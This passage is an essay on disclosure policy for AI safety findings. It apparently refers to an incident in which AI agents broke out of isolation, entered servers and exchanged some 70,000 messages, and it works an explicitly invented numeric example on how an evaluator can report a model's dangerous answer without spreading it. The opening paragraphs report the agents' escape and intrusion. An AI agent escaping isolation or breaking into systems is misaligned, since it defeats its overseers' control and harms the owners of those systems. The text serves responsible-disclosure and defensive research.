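These findings document a serious weakness without giving attackers a command to reuse. Readers learn that the isolation failed, roughly how many agents took part, and what their goals seem to have been. That is most of what a legislator or another AI company would need to act. Readers can also use METR's count without reading the 70,000 messages. An outside investigator with access to the records can give the public a more reliable account of OpenAI's mistake than OpenAI can.

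A technical account of a break-in needs different redactions from an account of the agents' behaviour. Under the MLCommons test, the exact steps the agents used to enter the servers should stay private until Hugging Face and anyone else with the same flaw have fixed it. After that, they are worth publishing so others can check their own systems. The agents' messages to one another are mostly useful to researchers trying to prevent another such attack. They could still contain passwords or working attack code, so somebody should read them before they go online, though reading all 70,000 would be a lot of work.

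### An evaluator's choice

Suppose an evaluator is writing a paper about a model that gives dangerous instructions, and finds that someone has already posted one of the model's answers on a small forum. The evaluator could quote the answer in the paper, describe it, or show it only to vetted readers.

The following numbers are invented. Two hundred people who would like to misuse the instructions will read the paper or its news coverage. Five of them have already seen the forum post. A person who sees the instructions has a 1% chance of being able to use them, because most people can't tell whether the instructions are correct. If the evaluator says they are correct, the chance rises to 3%. A description of the answer leads ten more people to find the post. Five vetted readers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the text and the verdict to everyone, so the risk of a leak is about 0.5%.

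| What the evaluator does | Who sees the instructions | Expected number of people able to use them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 5 | 0.05 | – |
| Quotes the answer and says it is correct | 200 | 6.00 | 5.95 |
| Quotes it without a verdict | 200 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Describes it and says it is correct | 15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Describes it without a verdict | 15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Shows it only to five vetted readers | 5, unless it leaks | 0.08 | 0.03 |

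Quoting the answer with a verdict adds about sixty times as much danger as describing it without one. The forum post barely changes this, because 195 of the 200 people had not seen it.

If the post had gone viral and 195 of them had already seen it, quoting the answer without a verdict would add only 0.05 people. "It's on the internet anyway" is a good argument in that case. But quoting it with a verdict would still add about four people, nearly all of whom already had the text and would now know they can rely on it. A verdict would matter less for something people can easily test themselves, such as attack code.

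Leaving out the verdict is awkward because the paper's readers will want to know whether the model is dangerous. The evaluator can instead pool the results, writing that experts checked forty of the model's answers and judged twelve seriously harmful, without saying which twelve. Readers then learn how bad the problem is without learning whether any particular answer can be trusted. The evaluator should avoid pools so small or specific that a reader can work out which answers were judged harmful.

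The evaluator should probably describe the answer in general terms, leave out where it is posted, and send the full text to the developer and a few outside experts. The experts can check whether the answer is as dangerous as the paper claims, and the developer can look for a way to block similar answers. If the paper needs a quotation to show that the model agreed to help, it can quote the model's agreement and stop before the instructions.
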